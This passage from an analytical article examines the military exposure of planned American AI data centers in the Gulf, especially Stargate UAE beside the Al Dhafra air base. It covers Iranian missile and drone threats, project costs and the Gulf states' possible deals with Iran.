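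The United States is also likely to pay for some of this protection. No published term of the campus agreement commits American forces to defending the site, and Latitude Media notes that the executive order making domestic data centers a national security priority doesn't extend to Abu Dhabi. But American troops are stationed next to the campus at Al Dhafra. If Iran launched missiles toward both, air-defense crews would not have time to work out which missiles were headed for which site. Stargate UAE may therefore get some free protection, but the base is also one of Iran's main targets.

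CSIS predicted this problem just before the war. Washington's 2025 national security strategy gave the Middle East a lower priority, partly because the United States now exports oil. CSIS argued that hosting American computing there would tie Washington to the region more tightly than its official strategy implies. The American military was in the Gulf long before the data centers, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost of its presence to AI, but the campuses would make it harder to leave. Stargate UAE alone is a $30 billion project, according to The Straits Times. All 11 GW planned in the two countries would be worth nearly $500 billion, and American companies with considerable influence in Washington would own some of it.

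American protection also has limits. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait, the deadliest strike on American soldiers in this war, and military investigators concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent the loss of life, according to CBS News. If that is right, even a well-run defense lets some drones through, and a single hit in the wrong place can shut down a data center.

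The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that by late June the Gulf states had lost faith in the American security guarantee. They could respond by buying more of their own defenses, which would take some of the burden off the United States, or by making their own arrangements with Iran. Such arrangements might protect the campuses better than any number of interceptors, but they would also give Iran some say over what the host governments let American companies and the US military do there.
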